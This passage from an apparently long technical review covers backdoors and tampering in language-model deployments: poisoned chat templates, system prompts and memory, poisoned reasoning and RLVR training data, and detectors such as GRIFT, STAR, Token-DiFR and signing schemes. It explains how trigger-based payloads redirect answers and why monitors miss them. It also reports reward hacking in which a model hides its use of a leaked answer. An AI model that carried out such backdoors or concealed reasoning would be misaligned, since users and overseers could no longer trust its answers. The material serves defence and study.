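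Dilution also hides backdoors in the weights. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that typical evaluations can miss behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions. Unlike with tampered templates or stored state, a defender who suspects a backdoor in the weights can still look for evidence in the training data or the weights.

Dilution does not hide an attack without a trigger, such as Guo and Cai's poisoned system prompts. But the test questions must go through the live application, because the bare model never receives the altered prompt.

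### Gradients computed for inspection

Gradients recorded during training do not register prompt tampering, but a defender can also compute a gradient at inference, on a particular prompt and response, and discard it without updating the weights. This gradient depends on the prompt, so the invariance argument does not apply. Gradient Cuff, published in 2024, was an early method that used such gradients to detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

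The size of such a gradient may reveal little. The loss on a token is its surprisal, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the model's raw score for the token is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. If a payload makes the model 95% confident in a false answer, the loss is about 0.05 and the gradient is −0.05, the same as for a true answer given with equal confidence under a clean prompt. The false answer might be much less probable without the altered prompt, and STAR tries to measure that difference.

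The direction of the gradient may be more informative. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a loophole instead of solving the task. In one test, the prompt for a maths problem contains the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. The model uses this answer and writes plausible reasoning that never mentions the ID. Without the ID, it gets the problem wrong. A tampered prompt could likewise determine the model's answer while the written reasoning looks independent.

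Their method, GRIFT, works in several steps:

1. It selects the five layers of the model whose internal representations differ most from those of the layer before.
2. It attaches a small set of extra weights to each of these layers and leaves the original weights frozen.
3. For each prompt and response, it computes the gradient of the response's loss with respect to the extra weights.
4. It compresses this gradient into a shorter list of numbers, the fingerprint, and scales it to a standard length so that only the direction counts.
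5. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. An expert, whose role a strong language model played in the experiments, inspects 16 typical responses from each cluster to decide which one contains the reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues changed the hint to establish which maths and coding responses were hacked. If the model was right with a correct hint but wrong with a false one, they counted the response as reward hacking. They graded the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacked responses found. GRIFT scored about 80% on both coding and logic problems. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks whether the model can already give the answer, scored about 60% on both.

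These results show that gradients can carry information that the text of the reasoning does not, but GRIFT has not been shown to detect tampered prompts. The models in the study had learned to exploit the loopholes through training, whereas a payload redirects a model that has learned nothing new. The clustering needs a reasonable number of examples of each kind. GRIFT's F1 fell once more than 90% of the responses were reward hacking, and an attack that fires on one request in 1,000 would produce a far greater imbalance in the other direction. A defender also needs access to the weights, which users of closed models lack, and has to compute the gradient on the rendered prompt, because the conversation as the user sees it leaves out the payload.

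### Tampered logs as training data

The invariance argument also holds only if the model is not trained further. If an operator later fine-tunes the model on logs from a tampered application, the weights change.

Suppose a template adds a hidden payload when the user types a trigger phrase, and the wrapper logs the user's message and the model's reply but not the rendered prompt. Each affected log entry then pairs the trigger phrase with a wrong answer but omits the payload that caused it. A model trained on enough of these entries could learn to give wrong answers whenever the phrase appears. The backdoor would then be in the weights, and restoring the original template would no longer remove it.

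A low trigger rate might not prevent this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays roughly the same as the dataset grows. At a trigger rate of one in 1,000, a million logged requests would include about 1,000 affected entries.

The clean entries might even help the model learn the backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a model fine-tuned only on a small set of poisoned examples can fail to learn a backdoor, but that mixing the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format can produce a reliable backdoor. The poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature of the input goes with the bad behaviour. The clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so the contrast identifies the trigger as that feature. Logs from a single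 application are likely to contain this kind of mix.

Two studies of poisoned reasoning data show that the usual training signals might reveal little. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning in 10 of the 1,000 examples in a public dataset, all chemistry problems, so that it mentioned a fictional textbook. They left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. After training on the dataset, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model recommended the book in 79% of answers to questions about chemistry study materials, and never in answers on unrelated subjects. When the reasoning in the chemistry problems promoted a privacy product instead, the model recommended it in 69% of answers about online privacy.

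The second model scored 88.2% on MATH-500, up from 78.0% before any reasoning training, and 51.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 39.4%. These gains presumably come from the 990 clean examples and not from the poison, but they would still give a developer who looked at benchmarks a reason to keep the dataset.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried the perplexity filter. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples removed 18% of the clean ones, so at that threshold it did slightly worse than discarding examples at random. Another language model had blended in the altered reasoning, which was fluent and had ordinary loss. This is direct evidence that a loss statistic can fail even when the tampering is in the training data.

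Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tried to make a model solve the wrong problem. In their poisoned training examples, the reasoning started with one problem, such as finding the last digits of a factorial, treated it as equivalent to another, and solved that one instead. The questions and final answers were again unchanged. At the highest poisoning level, the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning ended on the wrong problem in 63.75% of tests, but its final answer addressed the wrong problem in only 14%. The model had learned from the clean answers in its training data, so it often abandoned the false reasoning when it began its answer.

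The two studies are consistent if planted content spreads more easily when it doesn't contradict what the model already knows. Unlike a book recommendation, a false definition of aromaticity, a basic concept in chemistry, does contradict it, and when Chaudhari and colleagues tried to teach the model one, the success rate was 43%. Logs from a tampered application could do more damage than the data in the second study, because the logs' final answers may be wrong too. In one variation, Foerster and colleagues added false final answers for one link in their chain of problems, and 84% of the model's answers for that link were poisoned.

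Benchmark scores in the second study did not clearly reveal the poisoning either. The most heavily poisoned model scored slightly higher than one trained on the clean data on GPQA (57.6% against 54.0%) and on a set of maths problems (89.8% against 89.0%). It scored lower on the AIME competition (33.3% against 43.3%), but that is a difference of three questions out of 30. When another language model screened the data for logical inconsistencies, it wrongly flagged 43.9% of the clean examples.

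### Altered templates in reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the developer formats each question with a template before the model writes its responses, known as rollouts, so an altered template could change what the model learns. There appears to be no published study of an attacker tampering with this template, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how the training works and from related attacks.

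In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of responses to each question. If rᵢ is the score of response i, the update depends on how that score compares with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes responses with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Suppose a payload instructs the model to give wrong answers, and the model is still right 14.8% of the time, the average in the template tests. In a group of eight independent responses, all eight would be wrong about 28% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from that group. In almost every other group, the correct responses would score higher, so training would push the model to disobey the payload. A payload that adds a link to an otherwise correct answer would not reduce the reward, so training would not systematically remove that behavior.

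An attacker who wants training to strengthen a backdoor has to make the reward depend on the bad behaviour. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026; not the DarkMind researchers) did this by poisoning the training prompts. Each poisoned prompt combined a harmful request with a problem whose answer a program can check, so that a model that refused the request also lost the reward for the problem. They added 200 of these prompts to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths then gave harmful responses to 67.1% of triggered requests, compared with 15.6% after clean training. Accuracy on general benchmarks was almost the same, at 65.0% and 64.7%.

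The overall entropy and reward curves showed no significant deviation from clean training. When Guo and colleagues looked only at the poisoned prompts, they saw harmful responses become more common and the spread of rewards shrink. But a defender doesn't know which prompts are poisoned, and those 200 prompts have little effect on the overall curves, just as a rare trigger has little effect on a benchmark score. Even without an attacker, a normal-looking reward curve is weak evidence that training is going well. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

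Less subtle poisoning does show up in training statistics. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on a single harmful example that rewarded bare final answers. The average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 in 58 steps, mostly within the first 20. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell afterwards, from 65.0% to 48.4%, so response length gave an early warning. That signal would be much weaker if the example were one of thousands.

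Another possible signal comes from the way developers divide the work. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one program, the inference engine, usually writes the rollouts, while a separate training engine computes the gradients. For each token, the mismatch ratio is

k = p / q

where p is the probability that the training engine gives the token and q is the probability that the inference engine gave it, both with the same weights. The two should match, which makes k equal to 1. Developers have reason to watch this ratio, because *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that even small disagreements can make training collapse.

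The ratio k could reveal an altered template that only the inference engine used. Suppose a payload leads the inference engine to give a false answer a probability of 0.9, while the training engine, working from the clean prompt, gives it 0.01. Then k is about 0.011, far from 1. But if the inference engine passes its exact tokens, including the payload, to the training engine, both compute probabilities from the same altered prompt and k stays close to 1. This is a prediction from the definition of k, and none of these studies tested it on an attack.

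Some models continue training after deployment. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that learn from the prompts they receive, and measures how injected prompts affect their safety and reasoning. For such a model, θ does not stay fixed after a prompt edit, so the invariance argument no longer guarantees that a weight monitor will miss the edit.

Developers already have a practical reason to check templates during reinforcement learning. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that even a missing newline can significantly degrade a model if it makes the production template differ from the training format. The training system it describes therefore renders the conversation with the production template after every step and stops unless the result exactly matches the text stored during the rollout. This check would catch an altered production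 template if the alteration changed any text rendered during training. A template with a dormant backdoor would pass unless the trigger occurred in a rollout.

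## Checking templates and stored state before the model reads them

Training monitors miss edits to templates, system prompts, worked examples and memory entries, but these are all text, so an operator can examine them directly. Most checks on this text need something to compare it with, which the operator may not have.

### Comparing a template with the original

The simplest check extracts the chat template from a downloaded file and compares it with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a small program for this. It computes a SHA-256 hash of each template, and changing even one character of a template changes its hash. If the hashes differ, the program lists the added and removed lines and gives a similarity score. It also returns a code that lets an automated build reject the file.

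Comparing a template with the developer's original catches every change, including an instruction that is always present, as in BadTemplate. But it doesn't show whether a change is harmful, so it would also flag the standing instructions and safety rules that organisations often add. It would flag a template that Fogel and colleagues wrote to strip fake role markers from the user's text and label the rest as untrusted. Combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, that template raised the average refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 61% to 73% across seven models.

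They conclude that false alarms make the comparison impractical at scale, but did not measure how often false alarms occur. For a company that downloads a few models, each alarm means reading a short list of changed lines. A platform has much more to read, but reviewing it all may be feasible. In April 2026, the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 520 hours, and after that only new templates would need review.

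Ignoring small differences would reduce the alarms, but it could miss a backdoor. The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both templates. If a backdoor adds eight lines to a 200-line template, with all lines of equal length, the score is 2 × 200 / (200 + 208), or 0.98. A harmless rewrite of the template could easily score lower.

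The original template has to come from the developer, because whoever published an altered file also controls the page it came from. If the developer's template suits the application, the operator can use it instead of the bundled one. For example, the program that ran the model in the shopping demonstration accepts a separate template file.

### Scanning for the structure of a backdoor

When there is no original to compare with, a program can search for the typical parts of a backdoor. Fogel and colleagues list three: a loop over the messages, a condition that tests the user's text for a particular string, and an instruction added to the system turn when the condition holds. Each has legitimate uses. The combination is more suspicious if the added text includes a claim of special authority, a web address or an instruction to keep something quiet.

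The researchers say that such a scanner would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. Two files they made themselves are weak evidence of how well the scanner would find someone else's backdoor. Their own safety template might cause a false alarm, since it also searches user text for fixed strings and adds instructions.

The description also leaves out some known attacks. In the shopping demonstration, the fields of a payment form activated the backdoor, so a scanner should look for conditions on any message, not just the user's. BadTemplate leaves the model to check for the trigger, so its template contains no such condition. An attacker who expects a scan can also disguise these patterns, so a clean result does not prove a template safe.

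### Comparing rendered prompts

An operator who has the original template can also run both templates on the same test conversations and compare the resulting tokens. This ignores code changes that don't affect the prompt, so it should raise fewer false alarms than comparing the templates line by line. It would expose BadTemplate in the first test conversation.

A backdoor with a condition in the template is harder to find, because the prompts differ only when the trigger is present. If the trigger occurs in a share q of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations all lack it is

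(1 − q)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs once in 1,000 conversations, rendering 3,000 conversations has a 95% chance of revealing the difference. A test of average accuracy would need roughly 670,000 questions because random errors obscure the effect, whereas a single triggered conversation produces an exact difference in the rendered text. Rendering doesn't require running the model, so an operator could replay months of logged requests, but this would miss any trigger that never appears in them.

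### What platform scans and a public survey found

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for known malware, unsafe methods of loading saved data, problems in model file formats and vulnerabilities in binary files. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with backdoored templates and report that the scans raised no warnings. They published a screenshot of one completed scan, for a version of Phi-4, and then removed the models. This is unsurprising because a template is a text string with ordinary control flow, and none of the four scans examines its meaning. Arif and colleagues hosted their altered wrapper as a web application on Hugging Face, also without triggering a security warning.

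In June 2025, Hugging Face said it would consider how it displays templates in future versions of its site. Fogel and colleagues write, in a paper that includes figures from April 2026, that neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio had committed to a fix.

The Splunk survey by Hodgkinson shows that template comparison can cover a whole platform. Its program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which contain the metadata, and took around ten seconds per repository. It found 24 distinct values in the main chat-template field and five in the field for tool use. When a file's template differed from the displayed one, the publisher had usually adapted it for different software.

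The survey's 156,000 files may have included only about one from each GGUF repository on Hugging Face. The site listed about that many repositories at the time, and Fogel and colleagues count roughly ten files per repository. A survey with that coverage could have missed a template altered in only one compressed version of a model, which is the arrangement Pillar demonstrated.

### Why a sandbox does not stop a harmful instruction

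Version 0.2.72 of the llama-cpp-python package fixed the code-execution flaw that Peng reported in 2024 (CVE-2024-34359). The remedy for this kind of flaw is a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks dangerous operations.

A sandbox limits what a template can do to the computer, but it doesn't stop a backdoored template from inserting a sentence in the prompt. The harm comes later, when the model follows that sentence. If the model controls an agent, the agent's tools run outside the template's sandbox.

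Defences written into the prompt did not solve the problem either. Fogel and colleagues tested three on Agent Security Bench. One put delimiters around untrusted text, another repeated the user's task after each tool result, and the third warned the model not to follow injected instructions. The table shows how often the agent used the attacker's tool.

| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Repeated task | Warning |
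|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 83.0% | 78.7% | 82.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.5% | 29.5% | 32.5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% | 11.5% | 16.3% | 17.5% |

The warning more than halved the rate for Mistral-8B, so the claim that prompt-level defences cannot reach the payload is too strong. But with the warning, Mistral-8B completed none of its legitimate tasks, even without an attack.

### Hashes, signatures and change records

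An operator's own system prompts and memory entries have no published original, so the operator has to create a reference to check them against. The wrapper can store a hash of each approved prompt and refuse to load any text that doesn't match. The hashes must be stored where someone who can edit the prompts can't access them. CodeWall reported write access to the whole Lilli database, and an intruder with that access could replace both a prompt and a hash stored beside it.

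A digital signature makes such a replacement harder. The holder of a private key computes the signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Without the private key, an intruder cannproduce a valid signature for an altered prompt. If xAI had signed Grok's prompts only after code review and its software had required a valid signature, an edit that bypassed review would not have loaded unless whoever made it could also use the key.

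Signing entries one at a time doesn't reveal that someone has deleted an entry or restored an older version that was also validly signed. An append-only record can reveal both by including the previous hash in each new one:

hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry and ‖ joins two strings. Changing or removing an entry changes every later hash. An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate them all, so the operator needs to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

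Zhang and colleagues propose logging a hash of each passage an application retrieves, along with its source, author and age. An unexpected change in the hash would show that someone had modified the passage. Hashing protects a memory entry only after the application has saved it. In the memory attacks that Atta and colleagues describe, the application itself saves the attacker's text and would hash or sign it like any other entry.

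Signed model files have the same limitation. A signature proves only where a file came from, so someone who publishes a backdoored template can validly sign it with their own key. Users also need to know whose keys to trust. If a volunteer quantised a model to compress its weights, the developer's signature on the whole file would no longer be valid. A separate signature on the template would remain valid, since quantising doesn't require any change to the template.

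### Tests of signing and TIF-BAH

Arif and colleagues tested SigStore, a system for signing software, in a common arrangement where the signature covers the model weights or software package but not the wrapper and metadata. On their five main models, the attacker's text still appeared in 75–82% of outputs, compared with 91–100% without a defence. They argue that signing the wrapper and metadata too would prevent the attack, but they did not test this. The argument holds only if users require a trusted maintainer's signature, because the attacker publishes the files in this scenario.

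It is also unclear why partial signing reduced the attack's success, since a signature that doesn't cover the wrapper cannot change what the wrapper does. The researchers attribute success rates below 100% to formatting, parsing and filtering of the output, but verifying a signature involves none of these. The attack's success rate was also exactly two percentage points lower with a wrapper scanner than with a metadata scanner on all fifteen models, which would be very unlikely in separate measurements. The figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking the defences.

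The paper that describes the attack also proposes a defence, TIF-BAH, which has two parts. The Template Integrity Filter fingerprints the running wrapper with SHA256(N(W)), the same function the attack uses, and compares the result with a trusted value. If the two differ, the application falls back to a neutral wrapper. The Behavioral Attestation Header then logs the wrapper's fingerprint and whether the backdoor's condition was met, so an investigator can later establish which wrapper produced an answer.

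In one controlled deployment, TIF-BAH stopped the attack and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Arif and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate or a detection rate across a range of altered wrappers. They estimate that the defence adds less than 0.5% delay, based on timing the attack's own checks, which added 0.29–0.46% on average. The estimate is plausible because the defence does a similar calculation, but it isn't a direct measurement.

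The fingerprint also misses some changes. It covers the wrapper but not the metadata, although the researchers say TIF-BAH verifies both. In one of their simpler test cases, the wrapper was clean but a condition in the metadata changed the output, which a check of the wrapper alone would miss. The check also ignores the comments and spacing that N removes. That may be acceptable for program code, but a model can read every character of a prompt, so prompts need a hash of the exact text. The researchers also acknowledge that TIF-BAH will accept a malicious wrapper if it is the trusted version.

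### Signed and encrypted reasoning

Some commercial model interfaces return the model's reasoning as a signed or encrypted block. The application stores this block and sends it back with the next request, and the provider verifies it before the model continues. If an intruder has changed a digit at the end of a calculation, verification fails. The model doesn't have to notice the edit, which matters because the models Napa and colleagues tested were poor at this.

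The signature protects only the content the provider signs. If the provider signs only the reasoning, an intruder can still alter the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's visible replies, tool results and agent memory. For example, an intruder could forge a reply confirming a customer's identity without forging any reasoning. Unless the signature also ties a reasoning block to its conversation, an intruder could replace the block with a genuine one from another conversation. And if the system prompt was already poisoned when the model reasoned, the provider will sign the resulting false reasoning as genuine.

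### Verifying a remote computation

A client that sends a prompt to a remote server may also want evidence that the server ran the right model on that exact prompt. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, describe a way to check this without running the model again:

1. The server runs the model and keeps the activations from each layer.
2. It sends the answer with a commitment, a short value that fixes the activations without revealing them.
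3. The client chooses some layers and positions to check.
4. The server returns the values at those positions, with proofs that they match the commitment.
5. The client verifies the proofs and recalculates a sample of the values from the model's weights, allowing for small numerical differences.

The server has to commit before it learns which values the client will check, so it cannot prepare only those.

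The proofs rely on a property of polynomials. In the simplest case, the server represents its values as a polynomial f. Its claim that f(ω) = y is true only if some polynomial q satisfies

f(X) − y = q(X) · (X − ω)

Suppose f(X) = X² + 1 and the client asks for the value at ω = 2, which is 5. Since f(X) − 5 = X² − 4 = (X + 2)(X − 2), the server can use q(X) = X + 2 in its proof. If the server claims 6 instead, it must divide f(X) − 6 = X² − 5 by X − 2. That leaves a remainder, so no valid q exists. TensorCommitments uses polynomials with several variables because they are faster to construct. In one test with 4,096 values, going from one variable to two cut construction time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

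Baser and colleagues compared their method with three others on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that took 10.2 seconds to answer. zkLLM proves every operation, SVIP uses a trained classifier, and TOPLOC compares last-layer activations, so the client must rerun the model.

| Method | Extra time for server | Time for client | Client GPU memory | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 803 s | 3.95 s | None | 100% |
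| SVIP | 1.7 ms | 5.6 ms | 1.4 GB | 67% |
| TOPLOC | 141 ms | 81 ms | 71.3 GB | 82.59% |
| TensorCommitments | 98.6 ms | 12 ms | None | 96.02% |

TensorCommitments added 0.97% to the server's time and 0.12% for the client. When attacks swapped names or adjectives in the prompt, it improved on TOPLOC's detection by 48%, though results varied widely. Neither that figure nor the 96.02% in the table gives the chance of detecting an altered prompt, because the first compares two methods and the second is an overall result.

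Because the client checks only a sample, its chance of catching a false computation depends on how much it checks. Suppose it selects a given layer with probability p, a share ρ of that layer's values are wrong, and it samples k of them. Its chance of detecting the error is then at least about

p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

With p = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and k = 20, the chance of detection is 44% for one request. If the server did the same thing on ten requests and the client chose its samples independently each time, the chance of catching it at least once would be over 99%.

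The method can also combine the commitments for a whole conversation into one value, which would let a client detect a later change to an earlier turn. In principle, it could expose a relay that adds hidden text to requests. But the server running the model would have to supply the proofs, and the client would need the model's weights, which are not public for closed models. The proofs also can't detect a payload that a tampered template adds on the client's side, because the server can process the poisoned prompt correctly and pass every check.

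## Checking answers and token probabilities

An operator can't always compare a prompt with a trusted copy. A relay can add text after a request leaves the operator's network, and a poisoned prompt may be the version the operator approved. The operator can still examine the answer and sometimes the probabilities of its tokens.

### Questions with known answers

The simplest check is to test the live application with questions whose answers the operator already knows. This works well against an instruction that is always active, as in Guo and Cai's poisoned system prompts. It works poorly when the instruction depends on a rare trigger, because most test sets don't contain the trigger and the average score barely changes on those that do.

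An operator can improve the odds of detection by including likely triggers in the test. Fogel and colleagues chose phrases that a particular group of users types without prompting, such as requests for precision, for references or for care with a task. An operator could collect similar phrases from the application's logs, add each one to a set of known questions and compare accuracy across phrases. With ten independent questions per phrase, a clean model with the average accuracy from the template tests (0.896) would get four or fewer right about once in 5,000 attempts, while a triggered one (0.148) would get five or more right about 1% of the time. A thousand phrases would take 10,000 questions. These estimates come from averages, and the procedure hasn't been tested. A model like Qwen3-4B, which still answered two-thirds of questions correctly under attack, would need more questions per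 phrase.

The test also works only if the payload changes something the test measures. A payload that only adds a link doesn't change the facts in the answers, so they would still be marked correct. Fogel and colleagues point out that one template can hold several pairs of triggers and payloads, each aimed at different users. A file with one known backdoor may therefore contain others.

### Replaying real requests

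An operator can rerun past user requests through a trusted template and compare the results, which avoids having to guess the trigger. An attacker who relies on users to type the trigger needs it to occur in real traffic, so a large enough sample will contain it. If the operator can see both rendered prompts, comparing those is the better first step. Comparing answers is useful when part of the prompt is hidden, as with a relay, or when a wrapper may have changed the text afterwards.

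Simply comparing two answers would raise many false alarms. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token then follows from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment at Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model, run 1,000 times on the same input, produced 80 different outputs even though it always picked the most probable token.

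Their own method, Token-DiFR, avoids the problem by not writing a second answer. The checker feeds the prompt and the recorded answer to a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, and asks at each position which token the trusted copy would have chosen next. If ℓ is the model's raw score for a token, t* the recorded token and t̂ the preferred one, then the gap at that position, with no randomness in the sampling, is

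δ = ℓ(t̂) − ℓ(t*) = ln [p(t̂) / p(t*)]

The gap δ is zero when the two tokens agree. Rounding mostly matters when two tokens are nearly tied. If the trusted copy gives its most likely token a probability of 0.41 and the recorded token 0.40, δ is only about 0.02. A false answer should produce a much larger gap. If the model under the clean prompt gives the right word a probability of 0.95 and the recorded wrong word 0.002, δ is about 6.2.

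Most applications use random sampling. To check their output, the checker needs the random seed, the number from which the server generated its random choices, so it can add the same random amounts to the scores before comparing them. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, with about a million output tokens per configuration. They looked for faults such as weights compressed to 4 bits, a slightly wrong temperature (the setting that controls randomness), or a bug that occasionally caused a token to be picked without regard to the model's scores. The method detected 4-bit compression with an AUROC above 0.999 from 300 tokens, but smaller faults took several thousand. The study did not test altered prompts. The method averages its scores over many tokens, which suits a fault that affects every answer, but one gap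 of 6.2 among 5,000 tokens raises the average by only about 0.001. To find a rare payload, a checker should look at the largest gap in each answer. Karvonen and colleagues similarly gave more weight to large deviations when looking for rare sampling bugs.

The same difference affects how many requests to replay. Karvonen and colleagues argue that small samples are enough because systematic faults show up everywhere. A triggered payload shows up only in requests that contain its trigger, so a small sample can miss it. The table assumes a million requests, of which 100 contain the trigger. It also assumes 1,000 tokens per request and a price of $3 per million tokens, in line with the few dollars per million that Karvonen and colleagues give for generating text.

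| Share of requests replayed | Cost | Chance of replaying at least one triggered request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3 | 10% |
| 1% | $30 | 63% |
| 3% | $90 | 95% |
| 10% | $300 | nearly 100% |

Other obstacles therefore matter more than computing time. The operator has to keep users' requests, which may be private. The check also requires the model's weights, so customers of closed models can't run it themselves. Someone then has to investigate the mismatches, many of which will have innocent causes. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a test of companies serving the open model Kimi K2 found some whose tool-calling behaviour was only 61–72% similar to the reference version. A dishonest service could also answer correctly whenever a request looks like a test, for instance when the customer asks for output without randomness.

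Agents are harder to check because each step depends on the earlier ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a system that records every input that could vary, rebuilds the exact state before each step and calls the model again. Hosted models vary even with randomness switched off, so the system reports how often the new action matches the old one and does not guarantee that a run is reproducible. The replay also has to use a trusted copy of the stored state. If someone has edited a reply in the conversation history, replaying the request with that history will reproduce the wrong answer and report a match.

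### Why fluent text passes a perplexity filter

A cheaper idea is to flag text with high perplexity, which the model itself finds improbable. Random characters or clumsy insertions raise perplexity.

A payload can be well written, and the answer it produces is ordinary prose. A perplexity filter measures how probable the text is given the prompt, so an attacker who changes the prompt can make a wrong answer probable. Suppose a wrong answer has 20 tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9 under the altered prompt. The perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, the same as for a right answer given with equal confidence under a clean prompt.

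Scoring the same answer under the clean prompt can miss tampering, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. If 19 tokens keep their probability of 0.9 and the one wrong word falls to 0.002, the perplexity rises only to about 1.5. An honest answer to an open question, with a probability of 0.5 for each token, has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity also depends on the subject. Karvonen and colleagues note that a list of consecutive numbers has a lower perplexity than a list of random ones, though both may be correct. In their tests, someone running a degraded model could adjust the temperature until its average surprisal matched the honest model's, and a detector based on that average then did little better than chance.

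ONION, a filter from 2021, removes one word at a time and measures how much the perplexity falls, so a meaningless word in an otherwise normal sentence stands out. With a tampered template, though, the user's message contains only an everyday phrase, and the template adds the payload after any filter on that message has run.

### How STAR scores a chain of thought

Park and colleagues designed STAR for inference-time backdoors. It calculates two probabilities for each reasoning token. Let x be the prompt and rₜ the token at position t:

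Qₜ = P(rₜ | x, earlier reasoning)

Pₜ = P(rₜ | earlier reasoning)

The second leaves out the prompt entirely. STAR then takes the difference of the logarithms:

sₜ = log Qₜ − log Pₜ

A large s means that the prompt made the token much more probable than the reasoning alone would have. In BadChain, for example, multiplying the strawberry money by 2.1 doesn't follow from anything in the solution so far, so P is low. The altered examples in the prompt include that step, so Q is high.

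One surprising token proves little, because any question supplies some names and numbers. STAR therefore keeps a running total, using a standard method called CUSUM:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

The constant k is an allowance that the method subtracts at every token. The total falls when the prompt adds less than this and never goes below zero. STAR holds g at zero for the first few tokens, where P is erratic because there is hardly any earlier text, and raises an alarm if g passes a threshold. Here is an invented example with k = 1, starting after the warm-up:

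| Token | Q | P | s | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 5.30 | 4.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 4.61 | 7.90 |

The first token adds less than the allowance, k. The other two are 200 and 100 times as probable with the prompt as without it. Park and colleagues used k = 2, a threshold of 8.5 and a warm-up of ten tokens. With those settings, the three tokens would bring the total to 5.90, and one more like the third would raise it to 8.51, just enough for an alarm.

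The server already computes Q while it writes the answer, and one more pass over the finished text gives P. On GSM8K with Llama3 8B, this took 0.21 seconds per response. The baseline ONION, which needs a new calculation for each word it removes, took 8.95 seconds. The second baseline, Chain-of-Scrutiny, has the model check whether the reasoning is consistent, and took 1.15 seconds.

### Results against three attacks

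In their main experiment, Park and colleagues tested Llama3 8B, Llama3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on questions from GSM8K, ASDiv, CSQA, StrategyQA and Letter, five of the six datasets in the BadChain study. Two attacks were versions of BadChain, one triggered by a string of symbols and the other by a phrase. The third put the trigger and the rule for distorting the answer in the system instructions. They ran each attack 500 times.

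Averaged over the fifteen combinations of attack and dataset, the AUROCs are:

| Model | STAR | ONION | Chain-of-Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 0.996 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.999 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.969 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Llama3.3 70B | 0.956 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

ONION often performed close to chance. Chain-of-Scrutiny did much better, and on the 70B model it beat STAR in several tests. With the instruction attack on GSM8K, for example, it scored 0.991 and STAR scored 0.896. Its average is pulled down mainly by Letter, where it did little better than chance on the larger models. Park and colleagues ran both baselines themselves. Chain-of-Scrutiny normally answers only yes or no, so they had to change it to make the model state its confidence as well. The comparison may therefore not reflect how well the original method works.

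Several features of the test made the attacks easier to detect than a careful attacker's would be. In thirteen of the fifteen combinations, the attack prompts make the model write the trigger, or a sentence about it, in its reasoning. Such text is very improbable without the prompt, whether or not the reasoning goes wrong. The other two combinations are the instruction attack on the two sets of maths problems, where the rule is only to multiply the answer. In those two combinations, STAR still scored at least 0.979 on three of the models, so its detection didn't depend on the trigger alone. On the 70B model, it scored 0.896 and 0.945.

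A fifth model, Ministral 8B, appears only in an appendix. STAR's AUROC for this model was about 0.75 on both sets of maths problems, and at a false-alarm rate of 5%, STAR found only 23% of the attacks on one set and 16% on the other. In the same appendix, removing the warm-up lowered STAR's AUROC for Llama3 8B on Letter from 0.9998 to 0.07, meaning that clean responses nearly always scored higher than attacked ones.

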